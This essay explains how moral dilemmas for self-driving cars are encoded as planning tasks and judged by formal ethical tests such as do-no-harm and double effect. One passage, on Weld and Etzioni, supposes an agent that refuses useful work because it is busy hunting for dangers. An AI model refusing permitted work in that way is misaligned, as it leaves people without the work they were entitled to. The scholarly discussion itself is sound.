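Modellers have considerable freedom in how they encode a dilemma. In a later paper by a partly different group, *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) encode the switch case with no events and no tram. Their variables are whether the five will die, whether the one will die, and whether the decision is done. In the start state, it is already true that the five will die. The action "pull" makes it true that the one will die instead and completes the decision, while "refrain" only completes the decision. The totals are again 4 and −4.

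Krarup and colleagues, however, describe the case differently. Their goal is only that the decision is done, which has a value of 0, so refraining counts as a successful plan. In the earlier encoding, the goal is to save the five, and doing nothing fails to reach it. Under a principle that requires the agent to aim at something good, the agent therefore has a good aim in the earlier version but not in the later one. The later version also treats the deaths of the five as present from the start, so no action causes them. If the modeller had instead listed those deaths as an effect of refraining, a bystander who leaves the lever alone would count as causing them. One line of the task therefore determines whether the bystander causes the deaths or only allows them, which is the subject of the old dispute about doing and allowing.

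### The failed-brakes case in the same form

The failed-brakes case is structured like the switch case, but with a steering wheel instead of a lever and three possible paths instead of two.

| Part of the task | Content |
|---|---|
| Variables | wheel: straight, verge or barrier; car: approaching, on the crossing, on the verge or at the barrier; two people, person on the verge, passenger: each alive or dead |
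| Actions | steer to the verge: wheel = verge; steer into the barrier: wheel = barrier; the empty action |
| Event at times 1 and 2 | advance: an approaching car moves to wherever the wheel points, which is the crossing if the wheel is straight; a car on the crossing kills the two people; a car on the verge kills the person there; a car at the barrier kills the passenger |
| Start state | everyone alive, car approaching, wheel straight |
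| Goal | two people = alive |
| Values | two people: +2 alive, −2 dead; person on the verge: +1 alive, −1 dead; passenger: +1 alive, −1 dead; everything else: 0 |

Take the plan that consists of steering to the verge. The car turns its wheel in the first step, and at time 1 it moves onto the verge. The plan has now run out, so the program adds an empty action, and at time 2 the car kills the person standing there. The other two options work in the same way and give these results:

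| Plan | Two people | Person on the verge | Passenger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight on | −2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Steer to the verge | +2 | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| Steer into the barrier | +2 | +1 | −1 | 2 |

Three possible actions in each of two steps give a planner nine sequences to consider. Turning the wheel has no effect after the car's path is fixed at time 1, so these sequences lead to only three outcomes for the people involved, and no sequence saves everyone.

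So an action planner can represent a driving dilemma, and a small dilemma takes only a few lines. The task now includes the people the first version left out, how each of them would die, and a value for each outcome. The two swerves tie on total value and both rank above going straight, the same result as counting lives. These totals don't settle whether either swerve is permissible, which depends on the principle the program applies to the task.

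### What the modeller has already decided

The modeller makes several moral decisions before any moral principle is applied, and some of them don't look like decisions.

The values are the most visible. If the passenger counts double, at +2 alive and −2 dead, the totals become 1 for going straight on, 3 for the verge and 1 for the barrier. This breaks the tie, and driving into the barrier now scores no better than killing the two people on the crossing. The formalism doesn't favour either set of numbers, but somebody has to write them down, which is an improvement on software where the same preference is hidden among other settings.

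The choice of zero point also matters. The encoding counts a survivor as +1 and a death as −1. A modeller might reasonably count only deaths, with survival at 0, which would make the totals −2, −1 and −1. The order stays the same, so nothing changes for a utilitarian, but no total is above zero any longer. Lindner and colleagues' version of the principle of double effect requires, among other things, a positive final total, so every option would fail it.

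Under the same condition, it matters who appears in the task. Suppose the modeller adds a woman watching from an upstairs window, who is alive whatever the car does. She adds 1 to every total, so the total for going straight on rises from 0 to 1, which meets the condition. Nobody would think that a spectator makes it more acceptable to run over two people. This happens because the formalism adds up everything good in the final state, including things the car had no influence on. A careful modeller would therefore leave out anyone who is safe under every option.

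A planning task can also use one variable to represent a group of people. The two people on the crossing share a variable, as the five men on the track do, so the encoding can't describe a car that hits only one of the two. It also leaves out injuries. A modeller could add individual outcomes and injuries, but that would require more variables and leave more values to argue over. The encoding already has 96 possible states, and giving each of the two people a separate variable would double that number.

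Because the values of separate facts are added up, the value of one fact can't depend on another. If the modeller thinks it worse to kill someone on the verge, where cars aren't supposed to go, than someone on the road, they must build that judgement into the value for that person in advance. If a combination of facts matters, such as a death caused while the car was breaking the law, the modeller must create a variable for the combination and give it its own value.

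Only the final state counts towards the total, so the total can miss harm that happens along the way. If the car knocks down a cyclist, an ambulance arrives and the cyclist recovers, the final state contains "cyclist = well", as it would if the car had stayed clear. Lindner and colleagues leave it to the modeller to keep track of such harm by adding a special fact that becomes true when the harm happens and stays true. Disputes over overtaking could be written the same way, with lasting facts for a frightened cyclist and a crossed double line, and another fact for a passenger who arrives late. Writing these variables is quick, but it is much harder to decide how much a frightened cyclist should count relative to a late passenger.

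*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) describes another framework for this purpose. It expresses the agent's goals and values in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens when, and compares plans by which values they promote and how many. An agent can hold several values that no single plan satisfies. Like the Freiburg formalism, however, the framework can only represent actions with one known result. In the failed-brakes encoding, the person on the verge dies if the car goes there, and the chance that she might jump clear can't be included. Representing that chance requires a different kind of model that uses probabilities.

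The last decision is the goal. If the goal is "two people = alive", going straight on isn't strictly a plan, because it doesn't reach the goal, although Lindner and colleagues still judge the empty plan in their trolley cases. If the goal were "passenger = alive", going straight on would succeed and hitting the barrier would fail. Changing the goal wouldn't change the value of any outcome, but it would change what the car is trying to do, which matters to any principle that takes intentions into account.

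### How other systems represent these things

Researchers have built machines that handle ethical choices in different ways. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) compares ten of these machines, partly by how each represents actions and ethics.

The formalism most similar to the planning one is HERA, which Lindner and Nebel built with Martin Mose Bentzen in 2017. HERA represents a situation as a graph with arrows from actions to their consequences, and each ethical principle as a logical formula that a program checks against the graph. In the failed-brakes case, an arrow would run from steering onto the verge to the death of the person there. Nallur's main concern is that a human must draw the graph beforehand and the machine can't revise it when circumstances change. In the planning version, the modeller describes how the wheel and the car behave, and the program works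 out which sequence of actions leads to which death, but the description is still fixed in advance.

Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield took a different approach with a small humanoid robot. Every few seconds, a simulator inside the robot predicts how its next action would affect it and anyone nearby. The simulator scores the predicted states by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, so that harm to a human gets the largest negative number, disobedience a smaller one and damage to the robot the smallest. These scores take the place of u, and the simulator takes the place of the actions and events. Nallur warns that this arrangement is fragile, because a typing error that is still valid code could reverse the robot's priorities. A misplaced minus sign in u could have the same effect.

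Some systems don't use such numbers. Louise Dennis and colleagues, who worked on unmanned aircraft, write ethical principles as logical formulas and rank them by importance. The aircraft then chooses the plan that violates the least important ones. Other researchers have the machine learn the values. The healthcare robot GenEth derives its preferences from cases that ethicists have judged, in which each action satisfies or violates certain duties. In the work of David Abel and colleagues, the agent faces uncertain outcomes and has to discover a hidden utility function through experience. Nallur notes that even then, the designer has to make sure the agent can observe enough to learn ethical behaviour.

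Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, survey the field again and sort systems by whether their ethics comes from rules, consequences or examples. Researchers have used traffic laws and the British Highway Code as rules. The survey also borrows a distinction from the philosopher James Moor. A cash machine is an implicit ethical agent, because its programmers made it handle money correctly but it contains no representation of honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents moral principles and reasons with them. Deleting "steer to the verge" from the failed-brakes task would make the car an implicit agent, which never swerves at a bystander but contains no representation of the reason. The function u is a step towards an explicit agent.

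Writing all this by hand for every street would be impractical, and some researchers now give part of the job to a language model. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a prototype in which a user supplies a planning task and some broad principles, such as beneficence or privacy. A language model proposes specific rules, and the user corrects them and rates the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5. The system then turns the rules into action costs, runs an ordinary planner, Fast Downward, and shows the resulting plan beside the one produced without the rules. The paper illustrates why rules must fit the situation with a self-driving car that might be justified in taking an unauthorised shortcut to hospital when its passenger urgently needs a doctor, but not on a leisure trip.

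Costs are well suited to a choice like that one, which depends on how much a broken rule matters compared with a delay. They don't remove the difficulty with the footbridge, and the ratings from 1 to 5 are still a person's moral judgements. The language model also isn't yet reliable enough to work unsupervised. In an earlier evaluation, a version of DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in generating code 82.2% of the time. Zhong and colleagues therefore ask users to review both the rules and the code. To do that, users need to be able to read a planning task, and the researchers acknowledge that most of their intended users can't.

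## Judging a whole plan by its outcome and by the harm it causes

Once a modeller has written a dilemma as a planning task, a program can work out each plan's consequences and add up the values at the end. It still needs a rule for deciding from this which plans are permissible. A rule that rejects a plan if any single action makes things worse forbids some good plans and allows some bad ones.

Suppose an ambulance with a dying patient is stuck behind a self-driving car in a narrow lane, and the car can let it pass only by driving through a garden fence. A broken fence has the value −1, the patient's survival +5 and the patient's death −5. Breaking the fence lowers the total from 0 to −1, so a program that judged this action alone would forbid it. The whole plan ends with a broken fence and a living patient, for a total of 4, while staying in the lane ends with a total of −5.

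In the failed-brakes case, the same rule is too lenient. If the car steers to the verge in the first step, all four people are still alive at the end of that step, so the total is still 4. The person on the verge dies in the second step, when the car performs only the empty action. A program that checked the state after each action would therefore attribute the death to the empty action and not to the steering. Benninger points out the same delay in the trolley problem, where moving the lever hurts nobody until the trolley arrives.

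### Four tests for a plan

Lindner and colleagues therefore apply each moral principle to the plan as a whole. Let π be a plan and s(π) the state it leads to once the last event has happened. P is the set of all action sequences open to the agent, whether or not they reach its goal. R(π) is the set of reduced plans, each of which replaces some of the actions in π with empty actions. As before, u gives the moral values.

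| Test | A plan π passes if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | u(a) ≥ 0 for every action a in π | no action in the plan is bad in itself |
| Utilitarian | u(s(π)) ≥ u(s(π′)) for every π′ in P | no other course of action ends with a higher total |
| Do-no-harm | every fact f in s(π) with u(f) < 0 is also in s(π′) for every π′ in R(π) | each harm at the end would still be there whichever parts of the plan the agent left out |
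| Asimovian | every fact f in s(π) with u(f) < 0 is also in s(π′) for every π′ in P | each harm at the end would still be there whatever the agent did |

The Asimovian test is named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Its formula is the do-no-harm formula with P in place of R(π). Every reduced plan is also one of the sequences in P, so a plan that passes the Asimovian test must also pass the do-no-harm test. The reverse isn't true. Doing nothing always passes the do-no-harm test, because it has no actions to leave out, but it fails the Asimovian test if some action would have prevented the harm.

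The utilitarian test, as originally worded, compares the plan's final state with every state the agent can reach. In the failed-brakes case, those states include the moment before the impact, when everyone is alive and the total is 4, which is higher than the final total under any option. The comparison has to leave such moments out. Lindner and colleagues do this in their trolley cases, reasoning that the tram will move on whatever the agent does.

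### Leaving out parts of a plan

For the counterfactual do-no-harm test, the program works out what would have happened if the agent had done less. It replaces each removed action with an empty one so that the remaining actions keep their original times.

Removing one action can make a later one impossible. Suppose a car opens an automatic gate and then drives through it, killing a dog asleep on the other side. Driving through has the precondition that the gate is open. If the program removes the opening of the gate, an ordinary planner would reject the remaining plan as invalid, and the test couldn't determine whether the dog survives. Lindner and colleagues have the program skip any action whose precondition fails and carry on with the rest. Here it skips the driving and the dog lives, so the plan fails the test. Actions that remain possible can also have different effects in a reduced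 plan. If a bystander pulls a lever twice, it returns to its starting position, but removing either pull leaves it on the opposite side.

Under the skipping rule as Lindner and colleagues write it, a skipped action leaves the state unchanged. Taken literally, this would also cancel any event due in that step, so a car rolling towards a crossing would pause because its planner had tried something impossible. In Benninger's version, a skipped action counts as an empty one and the events still happen, which is surely what the rule was meant to achieve.

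The program must test removing actions together as well as one at a time. Suppose the car in the failed-brakes case starts one step further back, so that it has time for two commands before it reaches the crossing, and its plan is to steer to the verge twice. If the program removes either command, the other still turns the wheel and the person on the verge dies, so neither command seems to make any difference. The car goes straight on and the person lives only if the program removes both. This plan would pass a one-at-a-time test, but the same plan with a single command would fail, so a planner could pass the test by repeating a command.

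Removing all the actions at once is not enough either. Lindner and colleagues consider a plan that removes a harm already present at the start and then brings it back. For example, someone pulls a drowning child out of a canal and then pushes the child back in. The child is no worse off than if the person had done nothing, but would be safe if only the push were left out, so the plan fails the test. The program therefore has to try removing every combination of actions. A plan with ten actions has 1,023 reduced versions, and each further action roughly doubles the number, so testing long plans takes a lot of computation.

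Even with every combination, the method misses some harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before a rebel group would have killed everyone there. The bombing would pass the do-no-harm test because the refugees would have died anyway, yet it seems clear that the drone harmed them. Similarly, a car could run over a pedestrian and pass the test because a lorry would have done so a second later.

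Beckers and colleagues avoid this with a definition of causation that lets us hold some parts of the actual story fixed while changing others. The lorry never touched the pedestrian. If we hold that fixed and remove the car's action, the pedestrian lives, so the car caused the death. A modeller who prefers the simpler test can get a similar result by representing "killed by the car" and "killed by the lorry" as separate facts, since the first no longer holds when the program removes the car's action.

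### The verdicts on the failed-brakes case

The four tests give four different answers:

| Test | Go straight on | Steer to the verge | Steer into the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Utilitarian | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Do-no-harm | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Asimovian | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

The deontological test allows everything because the modeller gave every action the value 0. A modeller who thinks it wrong to steer at a bystander could give "steer to the verge" the value −1, and the test would then forbid it. But an action has the same value in every situation, so the test would also forbid steering onto an empty verge, unless the modeller split the action in two. Giving the empty action a negative value, in order to condemn going straight on, would make all three options fail, because the program pads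 every short plan with empty actions.

The utilitarian test forbids going straight on, which has a total of 0, and allows either swerve, since both total 2. Engineers would need to add a tie-breaking rule, even if it is to choose at random.

Under the do-no-harm test, the car may only go straight on. Removing the steering from the verge plan would save the person on the verge, and removing it from the barrier plan would save the passenger, so the test rules out both plans. It permits going straight on because that plan contains no action to remove. The program checks each harm at the end of the plan separately and never counts the new deaths that removing an action would cause. The verdict would be the same with fifty people on the crossing. Some people believe that one may never kill to save others, whatever the numbers, and the test represents that belief faithfully. But a manufacturer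 that adopted the test would commit its cars to the most extreme form of the belief.

The do-no-harm test can also allow a larger harm when a smaller one is possible. In Patrick Lin's dilemma of the girl and the grandmother, swerving left kills the girl, swerving right kills the grandmother, and going straight on kills both. Either swerve passes the test because its victim would also have died if the car had gone straight on. Going straight on passes because doing nothing always does. The test therefore allows all three options, including the one that kills both people.

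The Asimovian test forbids every option in the failed-brakes case, because for each death there is some option that avoids it. If the passenger were going to die whatever the car did, that death would not count against any plan. But the test can forbid every option when different options harm different people, as they do in most driving dilemmas. A planner that used only this test would then find no permissible plan, and the car would keep rolling and kill two people, which is one of the outcomes the test forbids. The result is more useful as a warning that the car faces a dilemma, and designers can program the software to apply another principle when this happens.

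A newer set of definitions has the same difficulty. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, a 2024 conference paper by Limarga, Song and colleagues, splits the Asimovian idea into two principles. "No new harm" forbids a plan that ends with a harm absent at the start, unless every available plan ends with it. "Remove harm" forbids a plan that leaves an existing harm in place, unless every available plan does. In their example, a robot is in a burning building full of employees. The employees will be injured unless the robot evacuates them at once, and the damage grows until somebody puts out the fire. If injuries and fire damage count equally, the robot has to evacuate first to satisfy one principle and fight the fire first to satisfy the other, so no plan satisfies both. Limarga and colleagues accept that this can happen, and show that ranking safety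 above damage would let the robot evacuate first and then fight the fire.

"No new harm" works differently from the do-no-harm test, despite the similar name. Limarga and colleagues say the principle expresses the idea that an agent should not be directly responsible for harm. However, their formula compares a plan with all the other available plans, not with a version of the same plan in which the agent does less, so it can't distinguish causing a harm from failing to prevent one. In the fire example, a robot that goes to the flames first violates the principle, even though the fire, not the robot, injures the employees. In the failed-brakes case, the principle would forbid going straight on as well as both swerves, because everyone is alive at the start and each death is avoidable.

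None of the tests handles the two trolley cases well. In Lindner and colleagues' encodings, the utilitarian test allows both pulling the lever and pushing the man, the do-no-harm test forbids both, and the Asimovian test leaves the agent with no permissible plan in either case. Only the deontological test distinguishes the two cases, because the modellers labelled pushing as bad. To distinguish them without that label, a test would have to check whether a death is a means to the goal, as the principle of double effect does.

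### What counts as doing nothing

The do-no-harm test depends on the empty action, which Benninger treats as neutral and always permitted. This is easy to accept for a bystander beside a railway, but a car moving at speed has no equivalent, because somebody must decide what its wheels do when the planner sends no command. The wheels could stay at their present angle, return to the centre, be steered along the lane markings or be controlled by an emergency routine. The first three may keep the car on the same path on a straight street, but on a bend they can send it to different places.

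Suppose the manufacturer has installed a fallback that steers into the barrier whenever the brakes fail, unless the planner overrides it. The planning task needs only two changes. The wheel points at the barrier in the start state, and a new action, "hold straight", sets the wheel to straight. Steering into the barrier now requires no action, so the passenger's death is no longer a harm the plan causes. Going straight on now requires an action, without which the two people on the crossing would live, so the do-no-harm test forbids it and allows only the barrier. If "hold straight" has the value 0 like the other actions, the other three tests give the same verdicts as before.

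If the fallback aimed the car at the verge, the do-no-harm test would allow only the verge. So whoever sets the fallback decides who dies, and whichever fallback they choose passes the test.

Even keeping the wheels straight when the planner gives no command is a decision by the company. One could still argue that rolling straight on is the right default, because it is what physics alone would produce and is closest to what a human driver who freezes would do. The fallback is a better default in one respect, because it is what would really happen if the planner did nothing, and that is what the test is supposed to measure plans against. But using the fallback only moves the moral question to a part of the software that the test doesn't cover. Engineers who use the do-no-harm test should therefore judge the default by some other principle before they judge any plan against it.

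Researchers who define harm in general terms have met the same problem. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) starts from the most widely accepted account, on which an action harms you if you would have been better off without it. The paper argues that it is more natural, and more general, to compare the action with a chosen default action or policy than with no action at all, as the wording suggests. Beckers and colleagues instead use a default utility, which is a level of well-being. On their account, an event harms someone if it causes their outcome to fall below that level.

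Their main example is a car on a highway that detects a stationary car ahead. It could alert its driver, Bob, but the alert would give him ten seconds to react, and the collision is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence instead, injuring him. If it had done nothing, both drivers would have been hurt much more severely. Bob nevertheless says that the car harmed him, because he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without being injured. Whether it harmed him depends on the default, the outcome with which his injury is compared. The car harmed him if the default is the escape he imagines, but not if it is the collision. Beckers and colleagues regard it as a strength of their definition that people can disagree about the default. The definition makes clear what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about, but a court couldn't use it to decide which of them is right.

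### Harm that is later healed

A much older proposal takes the state of the world at the start as its point of comparison. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined a construction robot that fills a pothole as instructed and leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. To prevent this sort of thing, they gave planners two kinds of constraint:

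- *dont-disturb(C)*: if condition C holds at the start, it must hold after every action in the plan.
- *restore(C)*: if condition C holds at the start, it must hold again at the end, unless the goal itself rules it out.

A *dont-disturb* constraint takes priority over the agent's orders, which in turn take priority over a *restore* constraint. The planner checks each new action against the *dont-disturb* constraints before adding it to the plan. Suppose a program has orders to free disk space and a constraint against destroying files that have no backup. If a paper has no backup, the planner can either copy it to tape before deleting it or leave the deletion out of the plan. The planner applies the *restore* constraints afterwards, by adding steps that clean up what the plan has disturbed.

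These constraints and the do-no-harm test can give different results. A plan that injures someone who recovers before the end breaks a *dont-disturb* constraint, but it satisfies a *restore* constraint and passes the do-no-harm test because the final state contains no injury. In the canal example, the child is already in the water at the start, so neither of Weld and Etzioni's constraints applies, but the plan fails Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm test. Their test gives the better answer for the child. For injuries, a *dont-disturb* constraint seems closer to what people believe, since few would accept a broken leg just because it will heal.

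The older approach also assumes that only the agent changes the world. On that assumption, doing nothing leaves everything as it was, so it makes no difference whether a program compares a plan with the start state or with inaction. In traffic, the two comparisons give different results. In the failed-brakes case, for example, all four people are alive at the start, but two die if the car does nothing. If a program checked a *dont-disturb* constraint for each life against what happens in the street, it would reject all three options, as the Asimovian test does.

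Weld and Etzioni mostly set aside the second half of Asimov's law, which forbids allowing harm through inaction. They feared that an agent with a duty to prevent every harm might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers. A car with this duty might never take its passenger to the station.

### Plans that include their reasons

The deontological test leaves out the agent's reasons. Kant and his successors held that whether an act is right depends partly on those reasons, but a planning task cannot represent them. Its preconditions specify only when an action is possible.

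Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, offer a richer version. For them, an action plan is an action together with the reasons the agent takes to justify it. They write this as C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a), where a is the agent, C the reasons and A the action. If reasons justify an action for one agent, they must justify it for every agent to whom they apply. The plan therefore has to pass a generalization test:

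◇ₐ P( C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) for every agent x, and C(a), and A(a) )

P means that something is physically possible, and ◇ₐ means that agent a can rationally believe it. The agent must be able to believe that everyone could adopt the same plan while its own reasons for acting still held. A thief who takes a watch from an open display because he can get away with it fails this test. If everybody did the same, the shop would lock up its watches and he could no longer get away with it.

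Their driving example is an ambulance whose plan is to use its siren and lights whenever they would get it to its destination sooner. If the ambulance drives itself, the agent whose reasons count is the designer of its software. Suppose every ambulance used its siren on every trip, urgent or not. If most drivers then learned to ignore sirens, the siren would no longer save time, and the plan would fail. If the plan's reasons also included a patient's urgent need for a hospital, it would presumably pass, because sirens would stay rare enough for people to respect them. The deontological test can't distinguish these two plans unless the modeller lists them as different actions, because "use the siren" has only one label.

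The generalization test is less decisive in the failed-brakes case. A designer might plan for a car to steer to the verge whenever its brakes have failed and this would kill one person instead of two. The plan passes, because each such manoeuvre would still kill one person instead of two if every car did the same. The barrier option passes for much the same reason. The test rules out behaviour that works only as long as others don't copy it. For example, a car might push its way into junctions because other drivers can be relied on to brake. If every car did this, fewer would brake, and the reason for pushing in would disappear.

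To run such a test, a planner would need a prediction of what happens when everyone behaves the same way. Kim and colleagues treat this as a question of fact, which researchers could investigate by asking people how they would react. The planner would also need a statement of the reasons for the plan, and the result depends heavily on how they are worded. A plan to use the siren "because this is ambulance 12 and today is Tuesday" would generalise easily, because hardly anyone else could share that reason. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues require the most general reasons that the agent considers sufficient. Software doesn't consider any reason sufficient, so the reasons must be the ones its designer considers sufficient, and no program can check whether the designer has stated them honestly.

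Kim and colleagues treat generalization as necessary but not sufficient for ethics, so they add a version of utilitarianism and a principle of respect for autonomy. The autonomy principle forbids a plan that the agent must believe is incompatible with other people's ethical plans, unless those people have given informed consent. They apply this principle to a pedestrian who dashes in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Braking hard might cause a crash, but the driver behind may also escape unhurt, so braking is compatible with that driver's plans. Failing to brake is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, so the car should brake.

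In the failed-brakes case, all three options are certain to kill somebody, and the autonomy principle seems to forbid them all. But the principle makes an exception for consent. If the passenger had knowingly accepted the risk of being sacrificed when getting into the car, steering into the barrier could be the only option it permits.

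## Telling harm used as a means from harm as a side effect

Removing actions from a plan can't distinguish the footbridge case from the switch case, so Lindner and colleagues also define a test that keeps every action and removes one effect. In the footbridge case, the agent still pushes the man, but the test removes the effect that he ends up dead on the track. If the five men would then die, his death was a means of saving them.

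For the exact definition, let π be a plan, f a fact and g one of the facts in the goal. Then f is a means to g if both of these hold:

- g is true in s(π), the final state of the plan;
- there is some subset of the actions in π such that, if the program deletes the effect f from those actions and runs the plan again, g is false at the end.

The do-no-instrumental-harm principle allows a plan if no bad fact in its final state is a means to any part of the goal.

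One household example shows why the definition refers to subsets. A plan turns on a lamp and lights a candle so that an object in the room becomes visible. Both actions have the effect "room = illuminated". If the program deletes this effect from only one action, the other still lights the room. The object stays hidden only if the program deletes the effect from both.

Deleting the effect everywhere at once doesn't always work either. Suppose a button switches a light between on and off, and a plan presses it twice, so the light ends as it began. If the program deletes the effect "pressed" from both actions, the light still ends as it began, so the pressing seems to play no part. Deleting the effect from just one action leaves the light in the opposite state. The program therefore has to try deleting the effect from every combination of actions, just as it tries every combination when it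 leaves out actions.

Lindner and colleagues show that this principle can rule out a plan that the do-no-harm test allows, even though it prohibits only some of the harm a plan causes. Suppose the man on the footbridge is about to lose his balance and will fall to his death just after the tram has passed. Pushing him now passes the do-no-harm test, because he would be dead at the end anyway, but it fails the means test, because the five survive only if he dies early enough to stop the tram.

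### The five conditions of double effect

The means test is one of five conditions in Lindner and colleagues' version of the principle of double effect. The table applies all five to the two trolley cases and to the two swerves in the failed-brakes case, where the goal is "two people = alive".

| Condition | Pull the lever | Push the man | Steer to the verge | Steer into the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
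| No action in the plan is bad in itself | met | not met (−1) | met | met |
| The goal contains a good fact | met | met | met | met |
| The goal contains no bad fact | met | met | met | met |
| No bad fact at the end is a means to the goal | met | not met | met | met |
| The final total is above 0 | met (4) | met (4) | met (2) | met (2) |

The principle allows pulling the lever. It forbids pushing the man for two reasons, and only the first depends on the push having a value of −1. If the modeller gave the push a value of 0, the principle could still separate the two cases, because the program would still find that the five men die unless the big man does.

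In the failed-brakes case, both swerves pass. The two people would survive even if the person on the verge, or the passenger, survived the crash. Going straight on fails because it doesn't reach the goal, and its total of 0 would rule it out anyway. The principle therefore permits better actions than the do-no-harm test, which allowed only going straight on, but it doesn't settle the choice between the passenger and the person on the verge.

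The engineer can settle the choice between the barrier and the verge by changing the goal. If the engineer adds "passenger = alive", steering into the barrier no longer reaches the goal, and only steering onto the verge remains. Adding "person on the verge = alive" instead leaves only the barrier. Both added facts are good, so the principle of double effect permits either. A manufacturer could therefore choose the victim by how it writes the goal and then show, correctly, that the resulting plan satisfies the principle.

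The conditions on the goal stand in for the agent's intentions. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) describes two hypothetical driving systems that must each hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill them whenever it can. Only the other complies with double effect, although both have the same options and assign the same values to outcomes. In a planning task, the difference would appear as "dog = dead" in the goal, where a program can find it immediately. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider it impossible to verify a system that turns sensor data into actions without revealing any intermediate steps.

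The condition on the final total only requires it to be above 0, which is weaker than the "proportionally grave reasons" Lindner and colleagues described in their 2018 workshop version. Suppose there are five people on the crossing, three on the verge and one in the car, and each person counts as +1 if alive and −1 if dead. Steering to the verge kills three and gives a total of 3. Steering into the barrier kills one and gives a total of 7. Both pass, so the car is allowed to kill three people even though killing one would also save the five. Engineers could prevent this by having the car choose the permissible plan with the highest total, which would add a utilitarian step after the double-effect one.

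The condition on means has the opposite fault, because it ignores the size of the harm. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a smart home that would not evacuate its residents. Its model gives "lights on" a value of −1 and "people are safe" a value of 10. Without daylight, people can see only if the lights are on, so turning on the lights is a means to getting everyone out, and the principle forbids it. The same problem arises with the garden fence that a car broke to let an ambulance through. If the car can leave the lane only by breaking the fence, the broken fence is a means to saving the patient, and the principle forbids the plan even though the damage is minor.

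Philosophers who defend double effect usually have serious harm to people in mind. A modeller can reflect this by giving fences and electricity a value of 0, but the program will then also ignore them when it compares plans. A better solution would be a separate list of the harms that a plan may never use as a means.

### When an event does the killing

The definition of a means has a gap that matters for driving. It deletes effects only from the agent's own actions, but in the failed-brakes encoding the event "advance" causes all the deaths.

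In a variant of this case, the only alternative to the crossing is a slip road that curves back to it, and a heavy man is standing on the slip road. If the car goes that way, it hits and kills him, but his body stops the car and the two people on the crossing live. If he weren't there, the car would follow the curve and hit and kill them from the side.

| Time | What happens if the car steers to the slip road |
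|---|---|
| 1 | the car moves onto the slip road |
| 2 | the car kills the man |
| 3 | the car rolls on to the crossing and kills the two people, unless "man = dead" |

The man's death stops the car, so it ought to count as a means. But the plan consists of one steering action and some empty actions, and none of them has "man = dead" as an effect. The program therefore has nothing to delete, and the plan still reaches the goal and passes. Its total is 2, the same as for the swerves in the original case, so it meets all five conditions.

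Pulling the lever passes for the same reason, because the tram's advance kills the man on the side track. This verdict matches what most people think, but it would have been the same if his body had been needed to stop the tram. The footbridge verdict also depends on which action kills the man. In Lindner and colleagues' encoding, the push kills him in the same step that puts him on the track. In a more realistic encoding, the push would only put him on the track, and the tram would kill him when it arrived. His death would then no longer count as a means, and the program would reject the push only if the modeller had labelled the push itself as bad.

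The obvious fix is to delete the harmful effect from events as well as actions. Lindner and colleagues came close to this in the workshop version. Their informal definition there covers the effects of "an endogenous or exogenous action", meaning something the agent does or an event. But their formal definition mentions only the actions in the plan, and a plan contains only what the agent does.

With the repair, the program deletes "man = dead" at time 2, finds that the car rolls on and kills the two people, and classifies the death as a means. The verdicts in the original failed-brakes case do not change. If the program deletes the death on the verge, the car is still on the verge and the two people are still alive. They also survive if it deletes the passenger's death. Pulling the lever also remains permissible. The repair makes the search longer, because every harmful event adds to the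 combinations the program must try.

This gap is in the wording of the 2019 conference paper. *Felix Lindner Publications* also lists a 2020 journal article on the same subject, *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*. An engineer should compare the two papers' definitions before building on the 2019 one.

Whether the car should take the slip road is a separate question. Thomson described the tram version, in which the side track loops back towards the five, and doubted that an extra bit of track could make a great moral difference. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, most philosophers and most participants in experiments accept turning the trolley in such a case, although double effect forbids it. To allow for this, Frances Kamm proposed a doctrine of triple effect, which lets an agent act in a way that depends on a harm as long as the agent doesn't intend the harm.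 So the unrepaired test may give the popular answer here, but only by accident, since it would also allow the push in the realistic encoding of the footbridge.

### The blocked junction

Even the repaired test depends on how the modeller divides the world into facts. In *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier set out to build a formal model that a machine could base its ethical reasoning on. One driving dilemma is awkward for any such model. A human-driven car is about to hit a pedestrian at a junction. An empty driverless car can drive into the junction and block it, so that the human-driven car hits the empty car instead. This saves the pedestrian but injures the human driver.

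Suppose the goal is "pedestrian = alive", the pedestrian counts as +5 if alive and −5 if dead, and the driver counts as +1 if unhurt and −1 if injured. Blocking the junction saves the pedestrian but injures the driver, which gives a total of 4. One modeller uses separate variables for the collision and the driver's condition. If the program deletes "driver = injured", the collision still happens, the human-driven car stops and the pedestrian lives. The injury is therefore a side effect, and the doctrine of double effect allows the plan.

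Another modeller combines the two variables into a single fact, "crashed with injured driver", with a value of −1, because anyone who crashes at that speed will be hurt. If the program deletes this fact, there is no crash, the car drives on and the pedestrian dies. The injury is now part of a means, so double effect forbids the plan, even though the street, the cars and the injuries are the same in both encodings.

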